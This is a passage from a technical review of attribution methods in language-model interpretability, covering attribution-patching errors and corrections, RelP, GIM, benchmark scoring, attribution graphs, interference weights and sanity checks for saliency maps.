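The errors on factual tasks are harder to explain. Even with five steps, they ranged from 32 to 64 percent across the five models tested. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients along each head's own path, which equals the patching effect apart from sampling error. With ten points, the error on facts in Gemma-2-2B was 40.6 percent, almost the same as with the five-step correction. The two methods also agreed to within about half a percentage point on facts in Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

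Both methods seem to have converged on values that differ from the measured effects. They sample the path in different ways, so if coarse sampling were causing the errors, we would expect the errors to differ more. More points didn't help on Pythia-410M's name task either, where going from 10 to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3 to 18.5 percent. The target may change so abruptly somewhere on the path that both methods miss the change, or the path calculation and the actual patch may make slightly different changes to the network. Zhang and Wang don't give a reason.

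The problem seems to lie in a few important heads. In Gemma-2-2B, with two other kinds of replacement activation, one step reduced the median error on facts by about 79 percent. The problem also doesn't affect all path methods. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) integrated along the individual paths of 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B. On factual prompts, this left a total error of 1.76 percent over all neurons, compared with 1.73 percent when they measured about as many neurons exactly. This comparison is only suggestive because it involves neurons rather than heads.

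### Does the error come from downstream?

Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim is that most of the error comes from the downstream network's response, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They conclude that earlier fixes for local nonlinearities were bound to be incomplete.

They patched MLP neurons before the neuron's nonlinear function $f$ and compared the target's second derivative with $f''(z)$, the curvature of $f$ at the neuron's input $z$. Across three model families, the target's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using $\tfrac12f''(z)\delta^2$ as the correction produced errors above 750 percent.

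But $f''$ alone is not the neuron's contribution to the error. If the rest of the network computes $G$ from the neuron's output, then $T=G(f(z))$ and

$$T''=G'(f)\,f''+G''(f)\,(f')^2.$$

The first term multiplies the neuron's own curvature, $f''$, by the downstream gradient $G'$, which varies between neurons and can be negative. Suppose $G$ is linear, so the neuron's own function is the only source of error. If $G'$ is 0.1 for one neuron and $-5$ for another, the same $f''$ produces curvatures that differ by a factor of 50 in magnitude and have opposite signs. The correlation with $f''$ could therefore be near zero even if all the curvature were local.

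Changing a neuron's input from $z$ to $z'$ affects the network in exactly the same way as changing its output from $f(z)$ to $f(z')$, so any difference in error between estimates made at the input and at the output must come from $f$. Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2 percent before $f$ and 4.3 percent after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4 and 6.2 percent in Pythia-2.8B. For these neurons, most of the typical error therefore comes from $f$, and we can avoid it without extra computation by scoring the neuron's output.

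For attention heads, the claim is true almost by definition, because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which passes through only a linear map before it joins the residual stream. Any curvature must therefore come from later in the network.

Repairing one nearby nonlinearity can work well if it causes most of the curvature. The softmax repair by Kramár and colleagues removed many false negatives among queries and keys because the softmax comes directly after them. The repair can't correct curvature in later layers, but removing those false negatives didn't require that.

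Zhang and Wang left Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, out of their main comparison, on the grounds that it works at a different granularity. They did include it in a smaller test on Pythia-410M:

| Method | Error, attention heads | Error, neurons before $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| One-step correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

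This is not a strong test of AtP\*, because the method's softmax correction applies to queries and keys, while the test used head outputs. Zhang and Wang also wrote their own version of AtP\*, which they describe as linearising the softmax in the backward pass, whereas the original recomputes the softmax exactly.

In the main comparison, GIM, a modified backward pass by Edin and colleagues, had larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, its error was 54.7 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for attribution patching. But Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together, so there is no reason to expect it to match the effect of patching one head at a time.

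The main comparison also omits *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which might have been a serious competitor. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from a backward pass that treats parts of the nonlinear functions as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the name task, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The method needs only one backward pass and no second derivatives.

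### The reliability score as a detector

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could identify components with a relative error above 50 percent, using a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, which is the probability that a component with a large error gets a higher score than one without. Chance would be 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of the components, including 89 percent of those with large errors, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had large errors.

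The score is therefore more reliable for ruling out large errors than for identifying them. These figures imply that about 16 percent of all components had large errors, compared with about 3 percent of those the score did not flag.

The figures are hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.70, though. They would imply an AUC of about 0.79 even if the score ranked components at random within the flagged and unflagged groups. Either the figures describe different samples, or components with higher scores within a group tend to be less likely to have a large error. The sigmoid table shows how the second could happen. The patch from $-3$ to 7 has the highest score, yet its plain estimate captures 47 percent of the true change, compared with 30 percent for the patch from 3 and 3 percent for the patch from 6.

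The score did much better on components that the patch changes substantially. When Zhang and Wang set aside the quarter of components that changed least, the AUC was above 0.97 within each remaining quarter, in every model they evaluated. The same was true when they set aside the quarter with the smallest true effects, but identifying that quarter requires patching the components.

Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every component's effect, then correcting the estimates only for components whose scores exceed a threshold. On GPT-2's name task, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97 percent of the gain from correcting every head, with 28 percent of the computation. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7 to 19 percent of components. Correcting those reduced the median error by 10 to 30 percent, compared with 72 to 90 percent for correcting every component.

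The score contains $\delta^\top H\delta$, the same quantity that the one-step correction adds, so once we have computed a component's score, we already have its correction. Flagging components can therefore save compute only if the next step needs more compute than that correction, as a multi-step correction or an actual patch does.

### Correcting or simply measuring

For a single component, measuring the effect by patching takes less time than correcting the estimate. Patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The correction takes at least one backward pass for that component alone, and Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

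Zhang and Wang mostly compare their compute use with that of integrated gradients, which would need ten passes for each of 1,024 heads on every prompt. They estimate this would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. But patching takes only one forward pass per head, and Zhang and Wang had to patch the same heads anyway to measure the true effects.

They explain the method's speed on large models by a shortcut. Instead of computing a separate product for each head, they describe changing all the heads at once, computing one Hessian-vector product, and reading off each head's part of it. This takes only two backward passes per prompt, but it calculates something else. For head $i$ it gives

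$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i\cdot\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j \quad\text{instead of}\quad \tfrac12\,\delta_i\cdot H_{ii}\delta_i,$$

so it includes the head's interactions with all the others. Take $T=ab$ again, but now with $a$ and $b$ as separate components. At $(2,3)$, the plain estimate of the effect of setting either one to zero is $-6$, which is exact. The shared product adds 3 to each estimate and makes both wrong.

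In large models, the interactions can be much larger than the quantity we want, which is each head's own curvature. On the name task in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared this curvature with the combined size of the head's interactions (the square root of their summed squares). With all 1,152 heads included, the interactions were 77 times as large at the median. The team also timed 1,600 patches at 14 seconds and 400 Hessian-vector products at 52 seconds on the same model's factual task, so one product took as long as about 15 patches.

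### Learning from a few exact measurements

Since patches are relatively fast, Zhang and colleagues use a small number of them to correct the estimates they don't check. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on errors often having the same sign across components on the same prompt. If four estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, adding 0.2 to each reduces the total absolute error from 0.8 to 0.2.

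The method patches 256 neurons in a layer. It sorts the layer's neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and picks 64 at random from those groups. The other 192 are the neurons with the largest remaining estimates. The method adds the median error of the 64 randomly chosen neurons to the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch. The results below are for the name task in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, and give the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect.

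| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the neurons with the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than exact patching did for all 14,336, so there is little reason to use it on individual neurons. The plain estimates were already accurate in total, so Guided-AP's improvement is modest in absolute terms. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, and by 11 to 24 percent in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, compared with using the same time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Identification of the ten most important neurons was already nearly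 perfect and didn't improve.

The shift needs to be calculated from a random sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings, because those neurons' errors are not typical of the rest.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next, so averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily remove them. Zhang and colleagues measured this for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They split a set of prompts in half, and for heads checked in both halves, the average errors in the two halves had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.81. They then used 1,600 patches on 50 prompts to estimate the average error of individual heads, and added it to those heads' average scores on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent without any patching on the new prompts. They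 project that, in the settings where calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52 percent. A correction of this kind helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues had patched the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head's measured errors came mainly from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. They think this bias explains why the error increased.

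## Can a network be made linear so that attribution is exact?

A network can be made linear, but only by changing it. For a given input, we can freeze every nonlinear part of the network at the value it takes on that input. The rest is linear, so gradient times activation gives exact contributions. The frozen network has the same output as the original on that input, but it may respond differently when we remove or replace an activation, so scores that are exact for the frozen network can be wrong for the original.

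### Four rules

Suppose normalization rescales $(3, 4)$ to length 1, which gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the target is the first entry of the result. Gradient times activation gives scores of 0.384 and $-0.384$. These scores always add up to zero, because scaling the whole input vector doesn't change the output. If we freeze the divisor at 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the target. Setting the first input entry to zero lowers the target by 0.6, which matches its score. But setting the second to zero raises the target from 0.6 to 1, an effect its score of 0 misses, because the vector gets shorter and the network divides by less.

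An attention head's output is a weighted sum of values, $\sum_k A_k v_k$, and the rule for attention treats the weights $A_k$ as constants. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a value of 2 and 0.1 on a value of 0, its output is 1.8. The rule attributes all of that output to the value of 2 and none to the queries and keys that produced the weight of 0.9.

Activation functions such as GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a gate, usually a number between 0 and 1. For SiLU the gate is a sigmoid, so $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. At $z = 2$ the gate is 0.881 and the slope is 1.091, so gradient times activation gives 2.18. Freezing the gate, which means treating it as a constant, gives $2 \times 0.881 = 1.762$, exactly the amount the output falls when $z$ is set to zero. The frozen gate equals the output divided by the input, the same ratio DeepLIFT uses with a baseline of zero.

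With other baselines, freezing the gate can be less accurate than using the ordinary gradient. If a counterfactual input changes $z$ from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1.031. The frozen gate predicts a fall of 0.881, and the ordinary gradient predicts 1.091.

The last rule, the *half rule*, divides the gradient by 2 at each product. In many recent language models, an MLP neuron computes $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are both weighted sums of the residual stream. Freezing the gate leaves the product $gu$, which gradient times activation would otherwise count twice.

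### One gated neuron

Suppose two earlier components add $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ to the residual stream, and the neuron computes $g = a + b$ and $u = 2a + b$. Then $g = 2$, $u = 3$ and the neuron's output is $1.762 \times 3 = 5.28$.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 6.80 | 5.03 | 11.83 |
| Gate frozen | 6.17 | 4.40 | 10.57 |
| Gate frozen, with the half rule | 3.08 | 2.20 | 5.28 |
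| Fall in output when each is removed | 4.55 | 3.82 | 8.38 |

With both rules, the scores add up to the output. But each score is well below the effect of removing that component, because removing either component lowers both $g$ and $u$, and the effects of the two removals overlap.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the half rule restores completeness in gated MLPs. Without it, credit would double each time it passed back through a gated MLP, so the credit for a path through ten of them would be multiplied by 1,024.

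Dividing by 2 is inaccurate for some components. Suppose a component adds 1 to $u$ and nothing to $g$. Removing it lowers the output by 1.76. The ordinary gradient gives exactly this value, but the half rule gives 0.88. Edin and colleagues, who use the same rule, acknowledge this problem but found that the rule improved their scores.

### From relevance propagation to RelP

These rules come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to show which pixels an image classifier relied on. It starts with the value of the target at the output, calls this quantity relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The relevance of an activation $a_i$ is

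$$R_i = a_i\,\rho_i,$$

where the coefficient $\rho_i$ takes the place of the gradient. For a linear layer, the simplest rule makes $\rho_i$ the ordinary gradient. Other rules reduce noise or favour positive contributions over negative ones. Ali and colleagues worked out the rules for attention and normalization in 2022, and versions of the half rule go back to work on recurrent networks.

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, uses these coefficients in attribution patching. A component's score is

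$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\rho,$$

with $\rho$ computed on the original input. Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently. Since the baseline is now a counterfactual value, the scores need not add up to the actual change in the target, as the SiLU example shows.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts. The table gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

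| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across eight models, RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The gains were smallest for attention outputs, and in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, no correlation exceeded 0.62. These experiments didn't freeze attention, so the backward pass still went through the softmax as usual.

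A frozen gate's slope predicts patching better than the true gradient because the gradient describes only very small changes, and patching usually makes large ones. The frozen gate gives the average slope between zero and the present value, which is often a better guide to a large change. The results for the residual stream also fit Kramár and colleagues' suggestion that freezing normalization should help there, but they don't confirm it, because RelP freezes the activation functions too.

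### Softmax redistribution

Freezing attention removes the softmax from the calculation, so queries and keys get no credit. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, freezes normalization and uses the half rule but still passes gradients through the softmax. It aims to estimate the joint effect of attention scores that can compensate for one another.

If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the target with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score is

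$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

A term is small if position $k$ has little weight or if positions $j$ and $k$ contribute equally. For example, attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. If the values are 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is only 0.0017, because the second position contributes the same as the first and the third has almost no weight. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by 0.003. Setting the first two to zero together lowers it by 0.33, 50 times the sum of their separate effects.

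In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the weights after dividing every attention score by a *temperature* of 2. The weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the formula gives 0.019, about 11 times the earlier value (or about 6 times, if we also divide the gradient by the temperature). The result is larger because the third position, which contributes nothing, now has more weight in the comparison with the two useful positions.

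Edin and colleagues found this adjustment by experiment rather than deriving it from the joint effect. They also make what they call a naive assumption, that any change affects all the interacting scores. The temperature seems to matter less than the other two changes. They tested GIM's scores for input tokens by measuring how far the output fell on average as they removed the highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma 2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the average fall was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without the temperature, 0.37 without frozen normalization and 0.09 without the half rule. Most other combinations of model and dataset showed a similar pattern.

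### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares such methods on the same tasks. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The circuit tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

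In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's components or connections. The benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking, replaces everything else with counterfactual activations and measures faithfulness. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

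CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. CMD measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better. A circuit with twice the full model's logit difference raises CPR, but by CMD it is as far from the full model as a circuit with no logit difference.

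Both integrals weight all values of $k$ equally, so circuits with more than 20 percent of the connections get 80 percent of the weight, while circuits with less than 1 percent, which are easier for people to study, get only 1 percent.

Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP and 0.27 for random scores. On CMD, GIM was about level with EAP-IG. They suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, which matters less for CMD because it ranks connections by absolute value. They object that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful connections, since these then enter the circuit and lower its performance.

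The same results show that the benchmark doesn't test whether attribution scores match the effects of single patches. On the name task in Qwen2.5 0.5B, circuits built from actual patching effects had a CPR of 1.21, compared with 2.02 for GIM. On multiple-choice questions in the same model, the CPRs were 0.85 and 2.47. Patching measures each connection on its own, but testing a circuit removes thousands at once, so a method that estimates joint effects can do better. This also explains how GIM can do well on the benchmark despite its large errors in Zhang and Wang's tests.

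Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama 3.1 8B and reported only CMD. RelP averaged 0.08, tying with the plain gradient (EAP) and ahead of EAP-IG (0.10) and random scores (0.74), although they call it the best-performing method. It was better on the harder science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on the easier ones (0.15 against 0.11). We can't tell from these results whether GIM or RelP is better, because the comparisons emphasise different scores.

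*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from variation between examples, which freezing doesn't address.

### Attribution graphs

Even with every nonlinear part frozen, a circuit made of neurons can be hard to interpret. Learned features are often easier to interpret but harder to connect into a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse autoencoder feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer means accounting for all of them. A *transcoder* avoids this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output directly from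 its input, using a small number of active features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version to study language models at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The features and the predicted MLP output are

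$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with these features and freeze attention and normalization. They also add the difference between the real and the predicted MLP outputs back in as a constant. The result, which they call a local replacement model, has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. In it, the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

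$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s input with respect to $s$'s activation, with the nonlinear parts frozen. This is gradient times activation again. An *attribution graph* shows these connections between the active features, the tokens, the error terms and the output.

The connections into a feature add up exactly to its input. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 gets 3 from one feature, $-1$ from another and 0.5 from an error term. Its input is 2.5, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 2.5. If we remove the $-1$ connection, the activation rises by 1 to 3.5, as the graph implies. But if we remove the connection that contributes 3, the input falls to $-0.5$, below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0, a drop of 2.5 instead of 3. Each connection is therefore exact for the next feature's input but not always for its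 activation, and this discrepancy can carry over to later steps.

One graph traces how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for each of the last three words lead to features for that word's initial, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Another graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot, adds 36 and 59. One set of features computes the sum's last digit, 5, while others estimate its size, and together they produce 95.

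To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues reverse the sign of a group of features' activations in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as predicted. Reversing the features for a final 6 in the addition problem made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 plus 6, and they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

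### What the graphs leave out

Because the graphs freeze attention, they show which information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. It doesn't show that the earlier "Sally" matters because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter "B" but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some of their graphs "essentially useless".

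Their intervention tests also hold attention at its original values, so they don't reveal the problem. If changing a feature would make a head attend elsewhere, both the graph and the test miss that change.

In principle, we can attribute attention scores to pairs of features. If the query is a sum of contributions $q_i$ and the key is a sum of contributions $k_j$, the attention score is

$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j k_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} q_i \cdot k_j.$$

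The sum is exact once we freeze normalization, but if 100 features are active on each side, it has 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. The softmax that follows is still nonlinear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which the same group published in July 2025, explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs.

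The graphs also leave part of the MLP computation unexplained. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7 percent. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model on the features alone, without correcting the errors or freezing anything, its top prediction matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The error terms make the totals correct, but they have no inputs in the graph, so we can't trace them back. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

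Applying RelP to the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids reconstruction error, though their version also freezes attention.

A graph of active features also leaves out features whose inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When it answers a question about Michael Jordan, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The same problem occurs with a baseline of zero, which gives an inactive neuron a score of zero.

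The hardest question is whether the original model computes its answer the way the graph shows. A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately without using the same steps. For example, given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it omits the step-by-step amplification if the original model does work that way.

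Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model with the original in two ways. First, they estimated each feature's influence on another by adding up the absolute strengths of all the paths between them, after normalising the connections into each feature. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. Second, they made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly to blame, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the replacement model doesn't.

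These figures suggest that the graphs are a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby features. The graphs are weaker evidence for long chains of features, even though every connection in a chain is exact for the replacement model.

### Large connections that hardly matter

An attribution graph describes how a model processes one prompt. To describe the model in general, we could instead look at the linear connections between its features, or *virtual weights*, which are exact and don't depend on the prompt. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the vector that the first adds to the residual stream and the vector that determines how strongly the second responds.

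Models have far more features than dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. If we place three vectors of length 1 as far apart as possible in a plane, each pair has a dot product of $-0.5$. Each feature then suppresses the other two, whether or not this is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe such *interference weights* as a central obstacle to understanding a model beyond single examples. Avoiding them was the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs.

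In August 2026, the group published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which identifies interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They used a transcoder for the MLP and rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the last token, "E", follows "IN". We can calculate each path's contribution to the logits exactly, but no path promotes "E" most strongly. The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention path most strongly promotes "ely", and the MLP path promotes "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all the paths give it a fairly high score.

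To find out which weights matter, the study measures a weight's *effectiveness*, or how much it changes the output probabilities, and its *helpfulness*, or how much the loss rises when the researchers remove it. Let $a$ be the weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ the model's output probabilities. For weights that lead directly to the logits, effectiveness is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

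where the variance is over possible next tokens and the average is over the training text. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token whose probability is one in a million, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token whose probability is one half. The formula gives 0.0000045 for the first and 0.031 for the second, about 7,000 times as much, although the first contribution is six times larger.

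The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so size alone is a poor predictor of whether a weight helps, though for some features the largest weights are also helpful. One feature that responds to Chinese text has large weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as expected.

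Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. But more helpful weights remained than the original model had parameters, so removing interference didn't make the model simple. Larger models may have a different proportion of interference weights, but in this small one, a connection can be large, linear and exactly measured and still have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

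## Do attribution methods pass tests on randomized networks?

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if we erase that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into tests that researchers still use. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use a network, yet its output can look strikingly like a saliency map, so a sensible-looking map is not evidence that the map reflects anything about the network.

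### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces learned weights with random ones. In the cascading version, researchers randomize the output layer, compute a new attribution map, randomize the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain. In the other version, they randomize a single layer and keep the learned weights in the others.

In the second test, researchers shuffle the training labels and train a new copy of the network until it fits more than 95 percent of them. This copy has memorized the labels and does no better than chance on new images. If we shuffled the diagnoses for a set of CT scans, retrained the network, and got the same attribution maps, those maps couldn't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

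Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by rank correlation, using both signed scores and their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

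*Guided backpropagation*, one of the methods tested, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. The resulting map has clean, sharp outlines. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
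| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change at once, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Not described separately |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass and that the two guided methods fail, but two details weaken this result. Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure, because their SSIM scores for Inception v3 put it alongside the guided methods, among the maps that changed least. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomized. But with their own code, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomized the last layer of VGG-16.

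### Why a map can survive a random gradient

Gradient times input and integrated gradients fall in between because they multiply by the input, which doesn't depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors. The same thing happens in a hidden layer. Here are four activations with a gradient from a trained network and a random one:

| Activation | Trained gradient | Random gradient | Trained score | Score with random gradient |
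|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | $-0.9$ | 5 | $-9$ |
| 5 | $-1.2$ | $-0.7$ | $-6$ | $-3.5$ |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | $-0.3$ | 1.1 | $-0.03$ | 0.11 |

The rank correlation between the two gradients is 0. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is $-0.2$ when signs are included, but 0.8 when only absolute values are compared. Someone who looked only at which units had large scores would think that randomizing the network had changed the explanation little.

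In one respect this matters more for hidden layers than for pixels. A hidden activation depends only on the layers below it, so randomizing the layers above leaves it exactly as it was. Any unit that a ReLU has switched off scores zero before and after. If we add up the scores at one position of an image layer, and the random gradient's entries are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$, then the total has a standard deviation of

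$$s\,\lVert h\rVert,$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the activation vector at that position. The sign of the total is random, but its typical size is proportional to $\lVert h\rVert$. A heat map of absolute scores will therefore tend to show where the layer is active, whatever the later layers do. Such a layer has often already separated the object from the background, so the map looks sensible.

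In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier to measure its effect. The maps for Inception with the multiplier kept the image's structure as the weights became random, while those without it looked like noise from about the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions of any map. The equivalent for a hidden layer is to compare the attribution map with a map of $\lVert h\rVert$. If the two are nearly the same, the gradient has contributed little to the attribution map.

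On text, both versions changed as soon as the researchers randomized the top layer of BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They scored each word by adding up the scores of all the entries in its embedding, so positive and negative scores could cancel. They also note that the multiplier varies little for text. If every word's vector in the formula above has about the same length, multiplying by it can't make some words stand out.

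The plain gradient can also have this problem to some extent. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter to an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs, so they have the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge. The gradient map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

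### Backward passes that ignore later layers

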